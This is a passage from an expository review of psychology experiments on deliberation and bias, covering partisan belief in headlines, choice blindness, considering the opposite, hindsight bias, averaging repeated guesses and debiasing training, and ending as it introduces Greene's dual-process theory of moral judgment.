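The results matched the lazy account. The regression coefficients imply that a second look reduced the odds of believing a false headline by about a third, which would lower a 30% chance to about 23%. The effect was about the same for both sides' headlines. In an earlier test with 623 people, deliberation also helped them tell true nonpolitical headlines from false ones.

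Participants favoured headlines that suited their side about equally before and after deliberating. The estimated change in this preference was almost zero (0.004 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.17). For a headline that about 30% of people believe, the ends of that interval correspond to a change of three or four percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a small increase or decrease in bias. The title *Lazy, not biased* is only half right about these participants, because they did favour their own side.

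An unplanned comparison with the people who answered once, without being hurried, is further evidence against the motivated account. They were more likely than hurried people to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. They were also more accurate about the other party's headlines than the two-response group was on its second attempt. A hurried first answer seems to have influenced some people's second answers, so the two-response design may understate how much deliberation helps.

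Bago and colleagues acknowledge that few participants believed the false headlines, so the study may have missed the people most vulnerable to fake news. The experimenters also asked directly whether each headline was accurate, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed may be looking for amusement or for something to share with friends. Asking about accuracy could make deliberation more useful, as Kunda's theory suggests.

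Researchers have also tried to put people in a deliberative state of mind before showing them any news. In an online experiment published in 2024, one group of Americans weighed the pros and cons of an unresolved personal decision, a second planned how to achieve a goal, and a third went straight to the headlines. Among the 497 people analyzed, those who had weighed pros and cons were just as biased toward their own political side as the others. An exploratory analysis suggested that they believed slightly fewer fake headlines. But the researchers had excluded 59 people for implausible answers to the preliminary tasks, and the third group had no such task, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

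### Time pressure and political data

The motivated account might work better for complicated data like Kahan's than for short headlines. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) gave Swedish participants tables like Kahan's and randomly assigned them either 45 seconds per table or unlimited time. One table showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees, and another that companies with gender quotas had performed worse than others. The main analysis included 1,207 people, which was everyone who finished the survey except those removed from a small pilot for missing the deadline.

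People who saw themselves as "Swedes" rather than "World citizens" were 14 percentage points less likely to read a table about refugees correctly. Those who valued equality over free choice in hiring were 13 percentage points less likely to read a table about quotas correctly. No such difference appeared on a table about skin lotion.

The deadline reduced accuracy by about 18 points on refugees and 8 points on quotas. Strömbäck and colleagues concluded that it had no effect on bias, but their estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did. On the quota table, the regression estimate of the gap between people at opposite ends of a six-point scale of self-rated political views was about 28 points without a deadline and 14 or 15 with one. The motivated account predicts a smaller gap under a deadline, but this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The gap on refugees was also smaller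 under the deadline, but the evidence was weaker still.

Even a clear result in this direction would be hard to interpret because, as in the cooperation experiments, haste may just make answers more random, which would shrink the gap even if deliberation doesn't create bias. And even if extra time did strengthen bias, the unhurried group was still more accurate overall.

Strömbäck and colleagues also report that numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas. Neither interaction was statistically significant in their main regressions, so the apparent difference between topics may be noise.

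### Easy claims and difficult data

Each account could be right about different material. To judge a headline, people mostly need general knowledge, which may come to mind in a few seconds. Complicated data take more effort to interpret, and people can stop as soon as they reach an answer they like. On questions such as climate policy, they can also choose which articles to read and which experts to trust. Participants in these experiments couldn't look for more evidence, so the results may miss one way that long deliberation entrenches beliefs.

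If people rely on their politics because the data are hard to read, clearer data should reduce the partisan gap. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with about 1,000 British residents (*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, 2025). Some participants saw a table about whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms, and others saw one about a skin cream. Everyone saw their table twice, the second time with help.

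In the first experiment, the researchers gave people a text that explained the arithmetic. Accuracy across both topics rose from 53% to 63%, but answers about prayer rooms remained almost as biased as before. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages directly into the table, and the bias fell substantially. People got a second look in both experiments, so the clearer table probably explains the larger improvement better than extra thinking time does.

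This result fits the lazy account, because people who could easily see the answer mostly accepted it. It also fits Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion when they can't make a reasonable case for it. On either account, presenting information clearly may help more than telling people to think harder about a confusing table. Making the numbers easier doesn't always reduce partisan bias, though. In the earlier study that found no role for numeracy, the bias didn't depend on how difficult the problem was.

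Gustafsson and colleagues also found that in their first experiment, numerate people did much worse on the prayer room table (68% correct) than on the skin cream table (89%). Kahan had found a similar drop, but in this experiment numeracy did not widen the political gap. People with strongly authoritarian right-wing attitudes read the skin cream table correctly 68% of the time when the cream reduced rashes, but only 36% of the time when it made them worse. There is no obvious political motive for this difference, so some differences that look political in such experiments may have other causes. The main comparisons also included only people with especially high or low scores for these attitudes, roughly 320 in each experiment.

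### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better test would give people a motive without a prior belief. Researchers could invent a traffic scheme and randomly split participants into two groups. They would promise one group a donation to each participant's party if the data showed that the scheme had worked, and promise the other group the same donation if the data showed that it had failed. The donation would depend on the data rather than on the participant's answer, so nobody could help their party by lying. On average, the two groups would start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they wanted to find.

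The researchers would also randomly assign a short or long thinking time and an easy or difficult version of the data. If the lazy account is right, longer thought should improve accuracy even when the answer is bad for the participant's party. If the motivated account is right, longer thought should widen the gap between people who want the scheme to have worked and people who want it to have failed. If the gap widened only with difficult data, each account would be partly right. The researchers could also require some participants to show their calculations for every table, to prevent numerate people from stopping early.

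Such an experiment would need many participants because it has to measure a change in a gap. With *n* people in each of four groups (two motives and two thinking times) and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of that change is about 1/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, which means nearly 800 people per group, or about 3,100 for each version of the data. Strömbäck and colleagues had about 300 per group, which gives a margin of error of 11 points in a simple comparison, almost as large as the partisan gaps they found.

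A donation may also be a weak substitute for loyalty. People who don't care much about a few pounds going to their party may still care a great deal about being right on immigration. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a real political issue, and measure participants' beliefs about it several times beforehand, to better distinguish the effect of those beliefs from the effect of a motive.

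## Choice blindness and what people know about their own reasons

The political experiments measured people's conclusions but didn't test whether the reasons people give for a conclusion are the ones that led them to it.

### Nisbett and Wilson's claim

In 1977, Timothy Wilson, who later ran the jam and poster experiments, and Richard Nisbett argued that people may have "little or no direct access" to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. People know what they chose, but when they explain why, they often infer a cause from general ideas about what makes people act, much as they would explain a stranger's behaviour. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers chose between pairs of stockings and readily explained their choices. The pairs were identical, so no difference in quality could have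 been the reason.

An inferred reason can still be correct. Someone who buys an umbrella in a downpour can explain the purchase accurately, but so can anyone watching. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. If the observers' guesses were just as accurate, people probably had no special source of knowledge about themselves.

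*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how this line of research stalled. The results were inconclusive, and critics pointed out that one can't tell from a report's accuracy whether it came from direct access or from inference. Researchers also had no known false explanations from healthy people to compare with ordinary ones.

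Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare the weights people say they give to different features with the weights their choices imply. Vogel cites a 1971 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the two correlated at only 0.34. The brokers had a poor idea of their own weights, the *wᵢ* in the formula for choosing an apartment. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that people do much better in some other studies. They also noted that experimenters often ask about the weights only after a series of judgments, when people may have forgotten how they made each one.

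### The experiment with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice.

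On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the face she had rejected a few seconds earlier. He had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and he slid the hidden card across while his sleeve covered the original. He then asked her why she had chosen that face.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned later. After most of the other swaps, people gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

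Some of these reasons can't have influenced the original choice, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. They seem to have remembered something about their original choice without noticing the swap.

### The effect of thinking time

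The researchers also varied how long people had to choose, showing each pair for 2 seconds, 5 seconds, or as long as the person liked. The 2-second and 5-second groups did not differ significantly in how many swaps they noticed, but people with unlimited time noticed a larger share than those two groups combined (p < 0.05). Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps.

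Unlimited time didn't change how often people picked each face, though. The extra time may have helped people remember which face they had chosen without affecting their preferences. Most people in the 2-second group also said they had enough time to choose.

This experiment varied how long people had before choosing, not how long they spent explaining their choice. In their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues tested whether longer explanations would reveal more. They asked some of 80 new participants to give their reasons and encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute. The first group averaged 20 words and the second 97.

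### Real and mistaken explanations

If people normally remember why they chose a face, their explanations after a swap should sound different from explanations of real choices, perhaps vaguer or less confident. In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The 2006 paper used computer analyses to compare 228 explanations of real choices with 163 that followed undetected swaps, and found very few differences in the words or their meanings.

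Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which confabulation (giving a false account of oneself without intending to deceive) is normal and researchers would need evidence before believing an explanation. The similarity between the explanations is weak evidence for this, because in both cases people were looking at a face and describing what was attractive about it. "She has nice eyes" sounds the same whether or not the eyes mattered, so the explanations could be similar even if most people who explained a real choice were right. The comparison does show that a listener can't rely on fluency or confidence to recognise a mistaken explanation.

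### Moral and political opinions

Researchers have since reported choice blindness in about 60 studies, according to Vogel, including studies of jam, investments and religious attitudes. In some studies of moral and political opinions, people filled in a paper survey and the experimenter secretly altered some of their answers. When they later read the altered answers, many people defended them as their own.

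Attitudes can also shift toward the altered answer later. A 2018 paper by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reports lasting changes in political attitudes. In an online experiment by Vogel and his colleagues, people who had missed a swap between two faces were also more likely to choose the swapped-in face when they saw the pair again.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) uses such swaps to address an older dispute about whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. If the rating of the chosen item rises, the choice may have changed the person's preference. But the first rating may instead have been slightly wrong, and the choice may have revealed a preference the person already had. A swap can separate these explanations because people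 believe they chose the item they had rejected. If choices only reveal existing preferences, people should reject that item again.

A shift in attitude isn't necessarily an error, though. Someone who defends the opposite of her original answer may come up with good arguments she hadn't considered. People also seem to notice swaps more often when they feel strongly about an issue or are confident in their answer, so the reversals probably involve mostly loosely held opinions.

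### Whether people notice but say nothing

All these studies depend on participants saying that something is wrong. A participant who notices a swap might keep quiet because she thinks she made a mistake or doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi et al., 2025) argues that this happens often.

The researchers ran two experiments on a computer instead of using a card trick. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces in black and white. Each person went through 30 pairs, and on eight of them the computer showed the rejected picture as if it were the chosen one. People looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers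 told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified later | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps that people identified later | 87% | 53% |
| Other pairs that people wrongly identified as swaps | 3% | 9% |

With photographs, people later identified swaps they hadn't reported at the time almost as well as those they had. Ten of the 41 people never mentioned a swap during the task but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant exclaimed at the first two swaps that this wasn't the picture they had chosen, but then gave reasons for choosing it.

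The evidence from faces is less clear because people forgot almost half of the swaps they had reported. A rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose people noticed a share *s* of the swaps they didn't report, and later identified these as often as the ones they did report (53%). Suppose also that they identified swaps they hadn't noticed only as often as they wrongly picked other pairs (9%). Then 0.53*s* + 0.09(1 − *s*) = 0.29, so *s* is about 0.45. The same calculation for photographs gives about 0.95. On these assumptions, people noticed nearly all the unreported swaps of photographs but slightly less than half of those of faces.

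These estimates may be too high, because someone who learns about the swaps and sees a pair again may realise only then that she had explained the wrong picture. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that later reports are an indirect measure of what people noticed at the time.

In both experiments, pupils were wider after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when people said nothing. When people neither reported a swap nor identified it later, the increase was statistically significant for faces but not for photographs, for which there were only 16 such trials. Grassi and colleagues take the wider pupils as a sign that people noticed the swaps. However, pupils also widen with mental effort, and people's bodies might respond to a mismatch they aren't aware of. Every swap also showed people a picture they had rejected, which could affect their pupils for other reasons.

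Vogel, whose doctoral supervisors included Johansson and Hall, defends the original interpretation. He says an eye-tracking study by Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found very little difference in pupil size between unreported swaps and ordinary trials. Grassi and colleagues say the same study found wider pupils after unreported swaps, though not as wide as after reported ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the difference was small but reliable.

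Vogel's stronger evidence comes from his online experiment, in which 200 people chose between faces and could click a button to say they preferred the other one. Half were warned about the swaps and told to look for them. They had no reason to keep quiet, but they still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% among people who had no warning. Some people may not have been paying attention, but many probably failed to notice.

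The two experiments with faces are roughly consistent. In Grassi's, people left 40% of swaps unreported, and the calculation above implies that they hadn't noticed a little over half of these, or 22% of all swaps. This is close to Vogel's 24%, but the procedures differed, so the agreement could be a coincidence. A warning also makes people look more carefully, so the 34-point gap between Vogel's two groups doesn't measure how often people kept quiet.

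### Doubts about the experimenter

People may also be slow to report a swap because they assume that the experimenter doesn't make mistakes. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with computerised pairs of faces. In the first, 77 students went through 15 pairs, with swaps on the 7th, 10th and 14th. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error appeared after the 8th pair, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group, but told the other that he lacked the skills for this kind of problem.

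On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. In the second experiment, an actor in the waiting room either praised or criticised the laboratory. Students who heard criticism reported 25% of the first swaps, and those who heard praise reported none. In the third experiment, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the research team sound either more or less experienced. The groups again differed on the first swap but not on later ones.

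The first two experiments were small, and the difference in the third was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.037), but the result appeared in three different settings. This pattern doesn't show that participants who said nothing had noticed the swap. In the second and third experiments, people who doubted the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened, so they may have become more willing to act on a vague feeling that something was wrong.

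Even in the groups that doubted the researchers, fewer than half of the participants reported any given swap. In the first experiment, every participant had a button labelled "I chose the other card" next to the possible reasons, yet participants reported only about one swap in five. Because objecting was so easy, embarrassment probably doesn't explain most of the failures to report a swap. Some people could still have noticed the mismatch and decided they had clicked on the wrong face.

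### What survives of the claim that people invent their reasons

The evidence against choice blindness makes the original 13% a poor measure of how many swaps people notice, and it changes how to interpret the explanations they gave. Eight of Grassi's ten silent participants said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Someone who does this knowingly is going along with a strange experiment, so her explanation isn't evidence that she doesn't know her own reasons.

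Vogel's results suggest that some people sincerely give mistaken reasons, at least when they choose between unfamiliar faces and don't care much about the result. People notice more of the changes when the options are familiar or the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

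People may also know more about their choices than they usually report. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues used an elicitation interview, which guides people to recall an experience in detail. According to Marchant and colleagues, people detected 80% of swaps with the interview and 33% without it. Remembering which face they chose should at least keep people from explaining the wrong choice, though it isn't the same as knowing why they made the original one.

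Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim that people often infer their reasons remains plausible after these experiments, but the experiments don't show that people invent most of their reasons. A swap gives people false information about what they chose, so any explanation based on that information will probably be wrong. In ordinary life, people usually know what they chose, and the reasons they infer from that choice may well be right.

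### Judging one's own arguments

The same trick can test how carefully people check their own arguments. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Hugo Mercier asked people to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated what they believed were other people's arguments about the same problems, though one was their own.

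Some people recognised the argument as their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected it, even though they had made it themselves shortly before. This fits the argumentative theory, which predicts that people examine other people's arguments more critically than their own.

Participants rejected their own arguments, which they thought were a stranger's, more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The extra criticism therefore helped them tell good arguments from bad ones, and wasn't simply hostility to a stranger. This suggests that people sometimes accept a bad argument of their own even though they are able to see what is wrong with it.

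The percentages probably don't apply to everyone, since people who failed to recognise their own argument may have been less sure of it from the start. These problems also had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to moral or political questions.

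## Whether instructions to reflect reduce bias

In Trouche's experiment, people found more flaws in their own arguments when they thought a stranger had made them. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that a general request to think harder doesn't help much. Telling people what to think about might work better.

### Considering the opposite

The best-known instruction is to consider the opposite, or ask how one's current belief could be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it in two experiments with 150 participants. The first examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, which Lord and Lepper had studied in 1979 using research on the death penalty. For example, a death penalty supporter who reads a study finding that executions deter crime can ask whether she would still admire its methods if it had found that they don't.

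The second experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. A person who wants to know whether a stranger is outgoing might ask what she enjoys about parties, and almost anyone's answer will sound outgoing. Considering the opposite would mean also asking when she prefers to be alone.

The researchers got some participants to consider the opposite by telling them to, and others by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. They told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. People who only wanted to please the experimenters should have responded more to the instruction to be fair, because it made the desired behaviour more obvious.

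Lord, Lepper and Preston think people are biased because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. If so, telling people to be fair fails because they already think they are being fair, and the instruction gives them nothing new to do.

Later researchers applied the technique to anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found that a suggested value influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it.

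*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found weaker results. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite gave the supplier a lower rating for cost (5.75 versus 6.21) and were less inclined to use it again (68% versus 74%). The two groups' ratings of its service hardly differed. The first two differences were significant by a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance by the usual two-sided one. The original 1984 experiments also seem to lack a large preregistered replication.

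### When counterarguments are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found in experiments that thinking of many counterarguments reduced hindsight bias less than thinking of a few. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it.

In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students didn't learn who won. The others read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had. Some of these students then had to list two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Finally, they estimated how likely they would have thought the outcome was if nobody had told them.

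| What students did | Average estimate for the outcome |
|---|---|
| Read no outcome | 48% |
| Read the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Read the outcome, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Read the outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

Learning how the war ended raised people's estimates of the probability of that outcome by 10 points, which is the hindsight bias. Asking them for ten ways the war could have gone differently doubled the bias to 20 points. In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had to list ten thoughts gave the losing side a 24% chance of winning, compared with 45% among those who had to list two.

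Students found it hard to come up with ten ways for the losers to win (a median difficulty of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for coming up with two), and Sanna and colleagues think they took this difficulty as evidence that there couldn't be many. An earlier experiment by Schwarz and others supports this explanation. People who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, but the effect reversed when they could blame the difficulty on background music.

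The experiment with music counts against a simpler explanation, which is that the tenth argument is usually worse than the second, so people who write ten notice how weak their case is. Music gives people an excuse for struggling without making their examples any better. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports a similar result for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 alternatives increased hindsight bias, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

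In the experiment on the Gurkha war, asking for two counterarguments didn't clearly help, though the experiment is sometimes taken as a reason to ask for only a few. The difference between 58% and 54% could easily be due to chance, but with about 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The backfire effect also needs testing by other laboratories, because Sanna and Schwarz were involved in much of this research.

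Another solution is to give people the counterarguments. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that this was better at getting people to give up false claims than an older technique, in which people explain both possible findings before reading about either. The two techniques also differ in timing, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage came from sparing people the effort of thinking up explanations.

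### Averaging two guesses

Doubting a first answer can also help people estimate quantities. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was much closer to the truth than a typical guess. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) tested whether one person could get some of this benefit by guessing twice. They asked people eight factual questions, then repeated the questions without warning, immediately or three weeks later.

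Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. They estimated that guessing again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking another person, and that guessing again after three weeks helps about a third as much. In a preregistered replication, Steegen and colleagues (2014) found that averaging improved accuracy whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later.

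The average of two guesses can be better than both, even if the second is worse than the first. Suppose the right answer is 60%. Someone first guesses 50%, which is 10 points too low, and later guesses 74%, which is 14 points too high. The average is 62%, which is 2 points off. If the second guess had been 46%, 14 points too low instead of too high, the average would have been 48%, which is worse than the first guess.

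Whether averaging pays off over many questions depends on how similar the two errors tend to be. Suppose that first guesses are typically off by 10 points and second guesses by 14, with neither consistently too high or too low. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the average has an expected squared error of

(10² + 14² + 2*ρ* × 10 × 14)/4 = 74 + 70*ρ*.

The first guess has an expected squared error of 100. Averaging it with the second guess reduces this to 74 if their errors are uncorrelated, but raises it to 116 if the correlation is 0.6. Averaging helps only when the correlation is below about 0.37. A delay between the guesses probably helps because people forget their first guess and what made them think of it, so they are less likely to repeat the same error.

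In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a way to make a person's two guesses more independent without a delay between them. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than it did when people simply guessed again, but less than averaging with someone else's estimate. The method is a version of considering the opposite, except that the person doesn't have to decide which guess is better.

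In the example, a person who replaced 50% with 74% would have made her answer worse. Researchers who scored only her final answer would count the second guess as harmful, even though it contained useful information. Averaging only helps with estimating quantities, however. It doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the ball costs 10 cents or 5 cents.

### Having to justify a judgment

People may also think more critically when they expect to explain themselves to others, an expectation psychologists call accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will need to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate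 reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about people's reasoning rather than their conclusions.

The first two conditions matter because someone who already has an opinion can use the extra effort to defend it, and someone who knows the audience's opinion can just agree with it. Defending an existing opinion may be why a late warning made no difference in Tetlock's simulated murder trial. Similarly, an employee who has to explain a hiring decision to a manager with an obvious favourite may think hard about how to justify choosing the favourite.

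Even the right kind of accountability can't give people knowledge they lack. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites Richard Larrick's argument that asking people to justify their choices helps only if they know the best strategy for the task, and that in everyday life they often don't.

Some evidence suggests that accountability can make people fairer. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, cite a study in which it reduced people's favouritism toward their own group when they divided up resources. In a different task, paying people did not reduce discrimination in favour of attractive people, but practice with feedback did. People may therefore have needed to learn what they were doing wrong more than they needed a reason to try.

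### Instructions, delays and training compared

Isler and Yilmaz's large experiment compared these methods most directly, testing eight ways to encourage reflection and six ways to encourage intuition. Short waits and an appeal to reason had almost no effect, while payment and written reasons helped a little. The estimate for written reasons is uncertain, since the same method had a much larger effect (*d* = 0.47) in the 2020 study by Isler and his colleagues.

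Training worked best. In the long version, people answered three trick questions. One contained a false detail, like the question about Moses and the Ark, another tested whether they ignored base rates, and the third tested whether they judged how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After each question, they read the correct answer and an explanation of the mistake. They then wrote four sentences about what they had learned. The long version raised scores by 0.58 standard deviations, or roughly one more correct answer out of five. A short version, which gave the correct answers without detailed explanations or the writing task, had about half the effect (0.31).

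Trained participants also saw a reminder to pause and reconsider with every test question. The reminder probably doesn't explain the gain, because people who had to wait saw a similar message and did no better than the control group. The short version also worked, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from people discovering that they have just fallen for a trick.

That discovery might be less useful elsewhere. All five test questions had a tempting wrong answer, so a person could improve her score just by learning to distrust her first answer. For many everyday questions, most first answers are right, so the same habit would waste time and might lead her to abandon good answers.

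Asking people to recall a time when careful reasoning had served them well took a lot of their time and had no effect on their scores. A prompt to rely on emotion raised the number of tempting wrong answers by 0.49 standard deviations, but a prompt to rely on reason had no effect. Most people presumably try to reason through a puzzle anyway, so telling them to changes little. Some of those told to use emotion may also have deliberately given answers they could see were wrong.

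### Explaining the logic of a problem

Other researchers have trained people on one kind of problem at a time and recorded both their first and final answers. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) began with a preliminary test of 104 people who didn't already know the answer to the bat-and-ball problem. After trying it, participants read a short explanation, without algebra, of why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right. They then tried to work out the price of an apple in a problem with the same structure.

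The share of correct answers rose from 21% to 68%. After a second explanation, participants saw a third problem for a few seconds and had 2.5 seconds to choose an answer. Of those who answered in time, 54% were right, about twice as many as had solved the original problem. This test had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, although Raoelison and De Neys found that few people learn to solve such problems through repetition alone.

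The main experiments had a control group. In each of the first two, the researchers randomly assigned 99 people to do three practice problems either with or without explanations. Everyone answered test problems in the two-response format before and after the practice. Afterward, most of those who got explanations solved the problems with their first answer, so they had nothing to correct.

The bat-and-ball problem may be unusually easy to teach, because people have no personal beliefs about the price of a ball. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, therefore used problems that involve stereotypes. In one, people judged whether a brave person from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen was more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. The researchers explained that firemen may well be braver on average, but that some businessmen are brave too and the group has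 over 200 times as many businessmen as firemen. Training again improved people's first answers, both on these problems and on ones like the Linda problem.

After the last base-rate problem, participants explained their final answer. In the trained group, 40 of 50 people chose the right answer, and 35 of those 40 also gave a correct reason. In the control group, 32 of 51 chose the right answer, and 23 of those 32 gave a correct reason. Most trained participants had therefore learned more than just to pick the bigger group, though some may only have been repeating the explanation.

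In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte and colleagues tested all three kinds of problem on 147 French speakers, 70 of whom received training. The trained participants' first answers also improved. All 147 were unpaid volunteers, and 135 had a university degree, so the study extends the result to another language but not to people with less education.

Lawson and colleagues did not randomly assign knowledge of the rules, but Boissin and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive an explanation of the rule. The explanation improved people's answers, even when they had almost no time to think. Participants still had to think while they read the explanation, so deliberation may have helped by preparing them for later problems.

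### How far training transfers and how long it lasts

Boissin and colleagues retested people two months after training in both the bat-and-ball study and the stereotype study, and found that the improvement in first answers had lasted. That is impressive for an explanation that takes a few minutes to read, but participants saw the same kind of problem in the same format, which may have reminded them of what they had learned.

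It is less clear that people can use such training on different problems. Someone who has practised bat-and-ball problems could learn to halve the tempting answer. If an office has 150 pens and pencils and 100 more pens than pencils, the tempting answer is 50 pencils and the right one is 25. The explanations deliberately left this shortcut out, but people could discover it for themselves, and it would be useless on any other kind of problem. Similarly, knowing about base rates doesn't help someone work out what place she is in after she passes the car in fifth place. (She is in fifth.)

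Isler and Yilmaz's long training did transfer a little, since its three examples covered different mistakes from those the five questions tested. Axt and To describe further evidence of transfer. In one study, an interactive training program led people to look mainly for evidence that supported their beliefs (confirmation bias), showed them how biased they had been, and then played videos of experts explaining the mistake. This reduced confirmation bias in a new task, and a follow-up found that the method could also reduce other biases, including anchoring. Business students who had received the training later did better on a case study that usually elicits confirmation bias.

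In another study that Axt and To cite, training in logic worked only when people learned both an abstract principle and specific examples of it. The examples may help people recognise when the principle applies, which is probably harder outside an experiment. A manager who learned about base rates through examples about businessmen and firemen may never think of base rates when she interviews a charming job applicant, because nobody tells her how many charming applicants turned out to be bad at the job.

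## Moral judgments and choices to cooperate

Boissin and colleagues could tell that their training worked because the bat-and-ball problem has a right answer. Moral questions have no agreed answers, so researchers can't tell in the same way whether reflection improves a moral judgment. If a woman says it would be wrong to kill one person to save five, then decides after ten minutes of thought that it would be right, a researcher can report only that reflection changed her verdict.

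Her second verdict is not necessarily better just because she thought about it for longer. She might have spent the ten minutes looking for an excuse, as people seem to have done in Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) calls it a fallacy to assume that deliberate answers are correct by definition. Most studies therefore address narrower questions, such as which verdicts deliberation makes more likely and whether it protects people from influences that nobody would defend.

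### Greene's theory of moral judgment

The psychologist Joshua Greene has the best-known theory of which verdicts deliberation favours. He developed it to explain a puzzle about two imaginary cases. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the person, although both actions sacrifice one life to save five.

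Psychologists call a moral judgment utilitarian if it favours the action with the best consequences, and deontological if it fits a rule or duty, such as not killing. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene attributes typical deontological judgments to automatic emotional responses and typical utilitarian ones to controlled thought. The thought of pushing someone off a bridge provokes a strong feeling that few people override, but hitting a switch provokes only a weak one. This is a moral version of the default-interventionist model, and it predicts that deliberation will make people more utilitarian.

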